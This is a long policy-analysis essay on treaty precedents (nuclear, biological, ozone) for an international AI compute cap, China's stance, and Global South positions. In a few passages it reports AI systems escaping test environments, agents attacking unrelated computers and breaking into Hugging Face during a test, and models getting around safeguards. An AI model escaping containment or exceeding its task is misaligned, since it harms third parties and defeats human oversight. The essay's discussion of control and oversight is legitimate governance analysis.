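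Brazil has other motives for secrecy, including a programme to build a nuclear-powered submarine. Still, it kept making the old accusation after joining the treaty and now uses it as a reason to refuse stricter inspections. This is the best support in the nuclear record for the claim that such framing obstructs agreement. The problem could be worse for compute caps, because negotiators would have to keep tightening the thresholds as algorithms improved. The two-member council in the draft could impose tighter limits without Brazil's consent, but Brazil would then have a new grievance and would still control access to its data centres.

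### How far the treaty restrained anyone

Supporters of the NPT often cite President John F. Kennedy's 1963 forecast that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, whereas nine have them today. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval published in Russian translation, argues that the treaty doesn't deserve all the credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early programmes after the United States pressed them hard and promised them protection and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to get it.

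These examples weaken the case that the treaty caused restraint, though they do not disprove it. American pressure on South Korea was probably more effective because South Korea could point to a rule that its neighbours had also accepted. But the examples give little reason to expect signatures alone to stop a determined government.

The nuclear-weapon states have a mixed record on their NPT promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts. But Russia halted American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. Critics of the NPT can therefore argue that its weakest commitment was the disarmament promise made by the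 nuclear-weapon states.

Iran's case raises a related doubt about whether promised rewards will last. Wasil and colleagues recount how inspectors found Iran in violation of its NPT obligations after an opposition group exposed secret work in 2002. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran continued to comply at first, and Iran reduced its compliance only as the sanctions intensified. A country offered chips in return for restraint would want to know what stops the next American president from withdrawing them.

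### Whether peaceful nuclear aid spread weapons programmes

The promise in Article IV is risky because people who learn to run a reactor also learn things that help them build a bomb. If the risk proved large, it would count against giving countries AI technology as a reward for restraint.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Using statistical tests and case studies, he found that countries receiving assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially when they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that exporters regarded as innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

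*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had overlooked although it was the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. It also found evidence of danger, as countries that received IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle (the steps from preparing uranium to dealing with spent fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This result is uncomfortable for supporters of Article IV because the aid came from the body that was supposed to prevent proliferation.

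Both findings may partly reflect reverse causation, since a government already considering a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. Signed agreements are also a rough measure of what a country received. The debate began quickly with responses from Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), published as *Correspondence* in the same journal as Fuhrmann's article. Hymans (2011) went further, arguing in a study of Yugoslavia under Tito that civil cooperation can often damage a developing country's capacity to build weapons, depending on whom it empowers.

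Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tested whether countries that built or ran nuclear power reactors were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. They were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Among countries that did have weapons programmes, those with power reactors were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that political factors counteract this. Foreign purchases, visible buildings and inspections help intelligence agencies notice a secret weapons programme. A country with an energy programme also has more to lose from sanctions.

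The results are compatible because Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. A country can sign a cooperation agreement, train some physicists and never build a power station. It then has some of the knowledge but little of the dependence on foreign suppliers that Miller thinks restrains governments. On this reading, aid is safer if the supplier and the inspectors stay involved. Hosted access to an AI model allows such involvement, but many governments prefer downloadable weights precisely because the weights do not.

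### The quarrel over biological exports

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for all its members, so the dispute over discrimination has been about trade rather than the ban itself. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Article X gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and provides that the convention should not hamper their economic or technological development. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, so members can cite Article III to defend almost any refusal to export and Article X to support almost any complaint about one.

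In 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, a number of mostly Western countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls on chemicals. They added dangerous pathogens and biological equipment in the early 1990s. Iran became one of the group's fiercest critics. With China, Cuba, Pakistan, India and others, it argued that states which had renounced biological weapons should not face extra restrictions from a club they could not join. Members answered that they refused few export licences and that Article III required them to be careful. India dropped its opposition and joined the group in 2018, another sign that governments can change sides in such disputes.

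Countries joined the convention despite the quarrel, but it complicated the effort to enforce the convention. The convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a member, and that defectors rather than the convention's procedures exposed the programme. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. Critics of the Australia Group wanted the protocol to dissolve the group or at least let an international body review refused exports, but Western governments would not agree.

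In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. It promised more scientific cooperation and left the Australia Group in place. Many governments, including America's European allies, were ready to finish the negotiations on that basis. In July the United States rejected the text and said it could not support even an amended version. At the review conference that autumn John Bolton, the State Department's arms-control chief, justified the rejection by arguing that traditional arms control would not work for biological weapons, that the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information, and that proliferators would use it to undermine export controls. The negotiations never resumed. In 2022 members set up a working group with both verification and Article X on its agenda, but it had produced no protocol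 by 2025.

The American rejection directly caused the failure. No concession by Iran or China on exports could have saved a text that Washington refused to amend. The quarrel over exports contributed less, taking up years of negotiation and giving Bolton one of his reasons for the rejection. It might also have blocked the protocol later, since adoption required consensus and several critics of the Australia Group disliked Tóth's compromise, but nobody can know because the United States rejected the text first.

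Washington's concerns about company secrets and national security would apply at least as strongly to AI inspections. American intelligence agencies use the products of the same companies that inspectors would visit. Washington ended this earlier inspection treaty, which suggests that the Global South's language may not be the main obstacle to one for AI.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1987 its first members agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years and increase their use in the meantime. Mexico was the first country to ratify the protocol, and Brazil joined in March 1990.

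China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They complained that rich countries had caused almost all the damage and that poor ones would now have to buy expensive substitutes from those same countries' chemical companies. They had leverage because few of their roughly two billion people owned a refrigerator yet, and if those people bought refrigerators that used CFCs, the emissions could cancel much of the benefit of cuts elsewhere. The protocol also put pressure on them by banning trade in CFCs between members and non-members.

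At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones, which kept the ten-year grace period. They also created a fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of the change. If a refrigerator factory had to spend an extra million dollars to stop using CFCs, the fund could pay that million but not the cost of the factory. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $40 million each for China and India if they joined. The United States had opposed the fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it gave way shortly before the meeting in return for wording that the fund set no precedent.

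The London amendment gave developing countries power as well as money. They got seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the members from developing countries and most of those from rich ones. The amendment also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on money and technology from rich countries. If that help is inadequate, a developing country can notify the treaty's other members, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the matter.

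China joined the protocol in June 1991 and India a year later. By 2009 every UN member had ratified it. The fund has kept growing, with a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. China stopped producing CFCs for most purposes in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the deadline. The one serious lapse came to light in 2018, when scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11. They later traced about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

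In the Montreal Protocol negotiations, China and India used the accusation of discrimination to start bargaining. They attached specific demands to it, received most of what they wanted, and joined the treaty. Meeting their demands cost little because the problem was unusually easy to solve. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, no country's security depended on CFCs, and refrigerators work about as well without them.

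### What the accusation changed

China, India and Brazil joined the three treaties in these years:

| Country | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1992 | 1984 | 1991 |
| India | Never | 1974 | 1992 |
| Brazil | 1998 | 1973 | 1990 |

India and Brazil joined the ban on biological weapons, which applies the same rules to every country, within two years. Brazil took thirty years to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has unequal rules, and India never has. The ozone treaty was more lenient towards developing countries than rich ones, but India still waited to join until there was a fund to help developing countries comply, so even favourable rules were evidently not enough for a government that faced large costs.

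In the ozone case, the accusation caused a few years' delay but led to better terms. It also influenced the promises in Article IV of the nuclear treaty and Article X of the biological one, but those promises were vague and caused decades of argument about whether rich countries had kept them. The London amendment to the ozone treaty specified a sum, a payer and a committee. Negotiators who want the accusation to stop after signature have good reason to be as precise.

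India's refusal of the NPT is the only case in which the accusation seems to have blocked membership for good, and India also had a strong military motive. No major accuser in the three cases rejected terms that bound the powerful equally and also paid the accuser's costs. But all three negotiations produced treaties, so they leave out proposals that failed earlier. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union objected that this would preserve the American monopoly, and the plan failed. Stalin wanted his own bomb in any case, so this example does not isolate the effect of the accusation, but it does suggest that promising to give up a lead later is a poor way to start negotiations.

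### Where AI differs

The nuclear comparison is by far the most popular of the three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Some proposals copy the nuclear treaty closely. The *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions one by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful AI chips. According to the essay, nuclear history can inspire AI governance, but AI will be much harder to control.

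Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies develop AI, mostly for profit, and move faster than regulators. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) points out that the heads of these companies decide on their own whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But private ownership need not prevent a treaty. Private companies made CFCs, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants. Governments could regulate both industries because companies could give up the banned product and stay in business, whereas an AI developer's business depends on its largest training runs.

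AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear analogy puts too much weight on weapons and too little on prosperity, because AI is useful in almost every part of the economy. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have electricity from reactors, and one that gives up CFCs can still have refrigerators. A country that accepts a compute cap can keep using smaller models, but it loses the benefits larger ones would have brought to its hospitals and factories, and nobody can predict how large those benefits would be. Benefit-sharing would therefore have to cover a larger and less certain loss than the ozone fund did.

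The third difference is how easily violations can be detected. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and scientists detected illegal CFC-11 emissions by sampling the air, but someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) observes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Limits on publishing or sharing models therefore resemble the biological convention, where a forbidden programme can hide in an ordinary laboratory. A compute cap is closer to the nuclear case, since large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But detection becomes harder when inspectors must also look for small clusters, as they would under the draft agreement's threshold of 16 chips.

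So far, fear has also done less to build support for limits on AI than it did for limits on nuclear weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn abstract danger into political will. Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and reached the internet without authorisation, which alarmed Washington, but the essay argues that incidents without large-scale damage are unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for lasting oversight. A government that sees no danger will judge a restriction only by what it has to give up, so it will find an accusation of discrimination more convincing than governments did in 1968, when everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do.

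LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. The failure of the biological protocol gives their argument some support. A government that has not persuaded its own companies to accept inspections is unlikely to let foreign inspectors in, and poorer countries will notice if it asks them to accept inspections first.

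## What China would accept

China kept its weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear record doesn't show whether it would give up a technology it wants. Its proposals and official statements are better evidence, and they focus much more on limits that other countries should lift than on limits that China would accept.

### The peaceful-uses resolution of 2021

In the autumn of 2021, China submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. It was China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021). The draft concerned materials, equipment and technology that have peaceful uses but could also help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It did not mention AI, but AI chips fit that description well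 enough, and China later made much the same argument about them.

In the final text of *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), the UN General Assembly notes with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persist. It names no country and does not define "undue". Two other passages matter more for AI. The Assembly holds that the best answer to proliferation is "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". It also wants control arrangements to be open to every state and to let developing countries obtain what they need for sustainable development.

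The first passage would favour a uniform compute cap over American export licences. The second would make it harder to defend Scher and colleagues' draft cap, which would normally bar countries outside the agreement from buying AI chips. A developing country that refused to join could say it needed the chips for its hospitals and quote China's resolution in support.

China itself does not always follow the second passage. It keeps India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because India refuses to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the resolution contains no exception for countries that refuse.

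The vote was close for a resolution of this kind. The committee approved the draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, so only about 40% of UN members voted in favour. Three years later, China's resolution on helping poorer countries with AI passed without a vote. Many governments evidently support such help but would not join China in condemning export controls. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 27 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia, but not Brazil, India, Indonesia or South Africa.

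The resolution asked little of governments. It urged them to promote peaceful cooperation "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", a phrase that any exporter could use to defend its controls. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including examples of undue restrictions. The resulting United Nations report, published in 2022, includes replies from the United States, Britain and the European Union. The Assembly adopted a second resolution of the same title (2022) that December. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) still presented the effort as a way to strengthen the UN's role and protect every country's right to peaceful technology.

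None of this visibly loosened any export control. The United States announced its first restrictions on AI chips in October 2022, between the two resolutions. But China endorsed a text that favors universal agreements over national controls, and a government offering China a universal agreement on AI could point to that endorsement.

### Human control in the Action Plan and Xi's speech

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, together with the proposal for WAICO. The plan has thirteen points, which Basu summarises as cooperation on safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The official text, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as an international public good. It lists safety and controllability among its principles and calls on governments to assess risks,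 test AI systems, manage them in tiers by risk, and share information about threats.

A capability limit would need all of these, since nobody can enforce a limit without tests and agreed levels of danger. But the plan does not specify the level at which a developer must stop or who would check that it had stopped, so a government could carry out every point without preventing anyone from training a model.

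Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the same conference a year later. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a forum of China specialists hosted by Stanford University, treats his decision to speak in person as a sign of how seriously the Chinese government takes AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked governments to ensure that AI is "always under human control" and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted them to have laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. The danger of losing control of AI also led Scher and colleagues to draft their cap, so a Chinese negotiator could not easily dismiss it as an American invention.

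In the sentence after his call for human control, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security too far and "placing one country's security over that of others". He therefore accepts that the danger exists but can still reject any particular measure as a pretext. He also did not suggest that anyone should slow down, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

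Xi's speech mentions no thresholds or inspections, but this is weak evidence that China would reject them, because heads of state rarely announce inspection rules at a trade conference. His remarks on procedure are more informative. He wants a "consensus-based global governance framework" and an important role for the UN, which is hard to reconcile with a council of two great powers, even though such a council would give China a veto. Requiring consensus would give a veto to China, the United States and every other government, including those that think limits are premature.

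Some of the guests in Shanghai did think so. The day after the speech, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). On a panel the same day, Xue Lan, a prominent scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, called for international consensus and for national rules that work together. Countries could do both while keeping quite different rules, so he was calling for much less than a common limit.

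### An American proposal to slow down

In September 2026 Beijing had to respond to a more specific argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. The essay gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

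His plan had three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. The newspaper's columnist points out that nobody can measure that speed from outside, because a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

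The essay also backed measures against China. Amodei supported restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* quotes his condition that any global slowdown should protect "the lead of the US and its allies".

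The two halves are consistent if one accepts Amodei's assumptions. A leader that fears being overtaken can slow down to work on safety only if it is well ahead, and chip controls keep it ahead. His company would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, though that does not make the argument wrong. Beijing, however, would be agreeing to slow down while it was behind, with the controls that keep it behind still in force.

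### Beijing's reply

*Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, responded on Sunday with an editorial calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). On Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also said all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI". In his reported remarks, Guo does not address any of the three steps or whether progress is too fast.

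On the same Sunday, at a summit in New Delhi, Xi promised to help set up an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He was offering to spread models more widely at a time when American executives were discussing slowing down.

Each side could now quote the other to support its suspicions. A Chinese official who believes that safety is an excuse for containment can quote the sentence about protecting the American lead by Amodei, one of the industry's best-known safety advocates. An American who believes that China would never slow down can quote Guo, who complained about fearmongering when asked about an essay on a possible catastrophe. Both quotations are fair but selective, since Amodei also wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, and Xi had warned about loss of control two months earlier.

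Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, described Beijing's difficulty: if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The essay has no detailed answer. By the New Indian Express's count, it has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

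The form of a slowdown would also affect who gains from it. Suppose American developers train their models with ten times as much compute as Chinese developers. If a speed limit lets both countries double their training compute each year, and both do, the Americans will still use ten times as much after five years. If both countries instead accept the same cap on training compute, Chinese developers can catch up once the Americans reach it, provided they can get enough chips. A cap should therefore appeal more to Beijing than a speed limit, even though a low cap would force Chinese companies to stop their largest training runs.

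Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from a similar view of Beijing's interests. He argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might well get Beijing to negotiate, but it would also make the deal look more like the coercion that China complains about.

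Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which summarises his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But most of the essay is about American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how far AI may improve itself. Such laws would give Beijing better evidence of American restraint than an essay could.

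### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, by Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, proposes building on these steps to establish permanent talks on dangers that would hurt both countries, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. Bishop is sceptical that the politics will allow such talks.

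The United States and China agreed to limited cooperation on AI in September 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, so it is uncertain whether Beijing would have to tell Washington if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model.

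Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Indian news site Rediff (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The two parts of this statement don't quite match, because the second leaves room for autonomy in minor military actions. Rediff also gives the Chinese account, from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is more general than Bessent's version and does not mention military decisions.

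VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The two governments can therefore describe it differently, and neither has agreed to any way of checking it. The commitment also required little change in China's stated position. In March a defence ministry spokesperson had said that people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Keeping to the commitment could be harder. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents, and waiting for a person to approve each decision would slow them down.

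The Shenzhen understanding still counts against the strongest claims about the AI-divide framing. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips, but China accepted a shared principle on military AI while its complaint about chips was unresolved. The principle applies to both countries and doesn't preserve either one's lead. It also lacks the inspections that would make it demanding.

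### The American refusal of international regulation

The same week in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it has some bad elements that people have to watch.

The Trump administration has consistently treated AI as a race to be won. Basu recalls that Vice President JD Vance treated safety concerns as a hindrance to winning it at the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later, in New Delhi, the American delegation said it wanted the whole world to use American chips and models. In September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes this, he has little reason to accept a cap, because it would stop the country in the lead.

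The US refusal currently blocks a binding limit more directly than anything China says. A compute cap without the United States would leave out the country whose companies have trained most of the models above the threshold. The framing would be the obstacle only if Washington or another government offered China a mutual limit and China rejected it as discriminatory. Nobody has made such an offer. Washington similarly rejected the biological weapons protocol before its other critics had to decide.

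China's position is also harder to judge as long as Washington rejects every treaty, because Chinese officials can support human control and global governance without risking anything. They might withdraw that support if an American president accepted inspectors in Texas and asked China to accept them in Shenzhen.

The two obstacles are partly connected. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Basu describes it, limits diplomacy mostly to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Beijing's campaign at the UN, which uses the language of the AI divide, has probably made American officials more suspicious of UN rules. But Trump objects to anything that could stifle the technology, and he would presumably reject a cap even if China had never mentioned inequality.

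American policy could change sooner than China's. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She does not speak for a majority, but a change of government in 2029 could bring people with similar views to power. The AI-divide framing would then matter more, because China would have an offer to accept or refuse.

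### Three readings of Beijing

People who study China's position disagree about why it uses the language of injustice. One reading is that China wants to get rid of chip controls. Basu comes close to this, though he puts less weight on chips than on China's wish to reshape global norms to suit an authoritarian state. The chip-controls reading is supported by the peaceful-uses resolution, whose practical demands mostly concern exports, and by the commerce ministry's statements. In September the ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But if that were the whole explanation, one would expect Beijing to have welcomed the H200 chips that it left in Hong Kong.

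Chinese officials and many Chinese scholars say they are sincere in making equal treatment a condition for accepting limits. East View Press' *AI for good* reports that Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that misuse of the concept of security has badly damaged trust in technology cooperation. She names a cause of distrust but does not promise that China would accept limits if that cause went away.

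China's conduct under two older treaties that set the same rules for all members gives this reading some support. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention and admits the convention's inspectors. In September 1996 it also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although it had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests to the United States' more than 1,000, and the ban would have frozen that gap in experience. China first asked for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions but dropped the request, and it finished a last series of tests before signing. So Beijing has agreed to an equal rule that left it behind, once it had done what it considered enough testing. However, neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has never come into force.

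China's conduct toward India at the Nuclear Suppliers Group is evidence against the sincerity of its calls for equal treatment, as are its export controls on rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and electronics. But a government can sincerely want equal treatment from a stronger rival without offering it to weaker countries.

The third reading is that Chinese policy is divided and that safety researchers are more open to limits than trade officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft compute cap, argues for this in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It points to Chinese experts who warn of existential risk and to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that China presented in Paris in 2025. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs, but such signs are easy to find.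 In March 2024 leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement of "red lines". They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and they asked governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability.

That is far more specific than anything in the Action Plan or in Xi's speech. The signatories don't make policy and can endorse thresholds without having to explain to a Chinese company why it must cancel a model. But senior officials have also shown some concern about risk. The Los Angeles Times reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". He may count political dissent among those risks, which an international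 cap would not address.

These readings can all be partly true. The commerce ministry may mainly want chips, while the foreign ministry wants status and followers and the scientists want protection from a disaster. In that case, an offer from Washington would strengthen some of these groups against the others. An offer that combined a common limit with permanent chip controls would give the scientists very little to persuade their government with.

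### Conditions for Chinese agreement

Some of the conditions for Chinese agreement are in official texts, at least in general terms. Others are guesses about Chinese interests.

| Condition | Who has stated it |
|---|---|
| The limit binds the United States as well. | China, in general terms. The 2021 resolution calls for non-discriminatory agreements, and Xi opposes putting one country's security above others'. |
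| Many governments negotiate it, with a role for the UN. | China, in the 2021 resolution and Xi's speech |
| Developing countries keep access to peaceful technology and get help with it. | China, in both texts |
| It does not fix China in second place. | Inferred by Salib |
| Washington eases its chip controls, or says what would lead it to do so. | Inferred. Chinese officials demand an end to the controls but have not publicly offered a limit in return. |
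| Inspectors can check compliance without learning military or company secrets. | Inferred, since neither the Action Plan nor Xi's speech deals with inspection |
| China's leaders think the danger is worth the cost of stopping. | Inferred. Xi accepts the danger but has not accepted a cost. |

The inferred conditions are harder to meet. Washington could accept the UN's involvement without losing much, but easing chip controls would give up an advantage that Congress and both parties value. Washington could ease them gradually, for instance by allowing more chip sales each year that inspectors confirmed China's compliance. China would then risk stopping its training runs before the chips arrived, and it would remember that Washington restored sanctions on Iran while Iran was still complying with its nuclear deal.

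The last condition may matter most. The New Indian Express summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two AI powers. In one case, the leader would like to pause but the laggard would use the pause to get ahead. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from doing this, but a smaller supply of chips does not. A model with four parameters can't predict the Politburo's behaviour, but it suggests that American officials would gain more by sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing than the essay's single sentence on the subject implies.

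Washington could use the new dialogue to test some of this by proposing a joint ban on AI systems that help people make biological weapons, which was the lowest level in Amodei's plan. Both countries have already renounced the weapons themselves, and the ban would not require either to give up a lead or sell chips. If China refused even that, its complaints about discrimination would be a poor explanation for the refusal. If it agreed and then discussed how to test models for this ability, it would have gone further than it has in any official text so far.

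## What governments of the Global South have signed

Nobody has offered China a mutual limit, so one can only guess how it would respond. But several governments in Africa, Asia and the Middle East have signed calls for tighter control of frontier models. Their signatures are some evidence that the AI-divide framing has not made safety limits unacceptable to them, since they would otherwise have had good reason not to sign. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the texts require very little of these governments.

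### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the most important of these texts on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards and broke into real computer systems. It makes three requests:

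1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model is deployed, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
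3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. If an American company tested a new model and found that it had passed that level, the institution would have someone else confirm the result and then call governments to a meeting. The Call doesn't specify who would set the level, whether the company would have to wait for the meeting, or what the meeting could decide. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text isn't binding and that governments would have to negotiate all such details.

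A compute cap works earlier than a test of abilities, because it stops a training run for its size before there is a model to test. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July escaped during a test, so a meeting called after the tests might come too late. But an institution concerned with abilities could leave small server rooms alone. A physics department with 24 chips would have nothing to register unless it somehow built a dangerous model.

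Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspectors, whereas an AI institution would mostly inspect American and Chinese companies, because they build nearly all frontier models.

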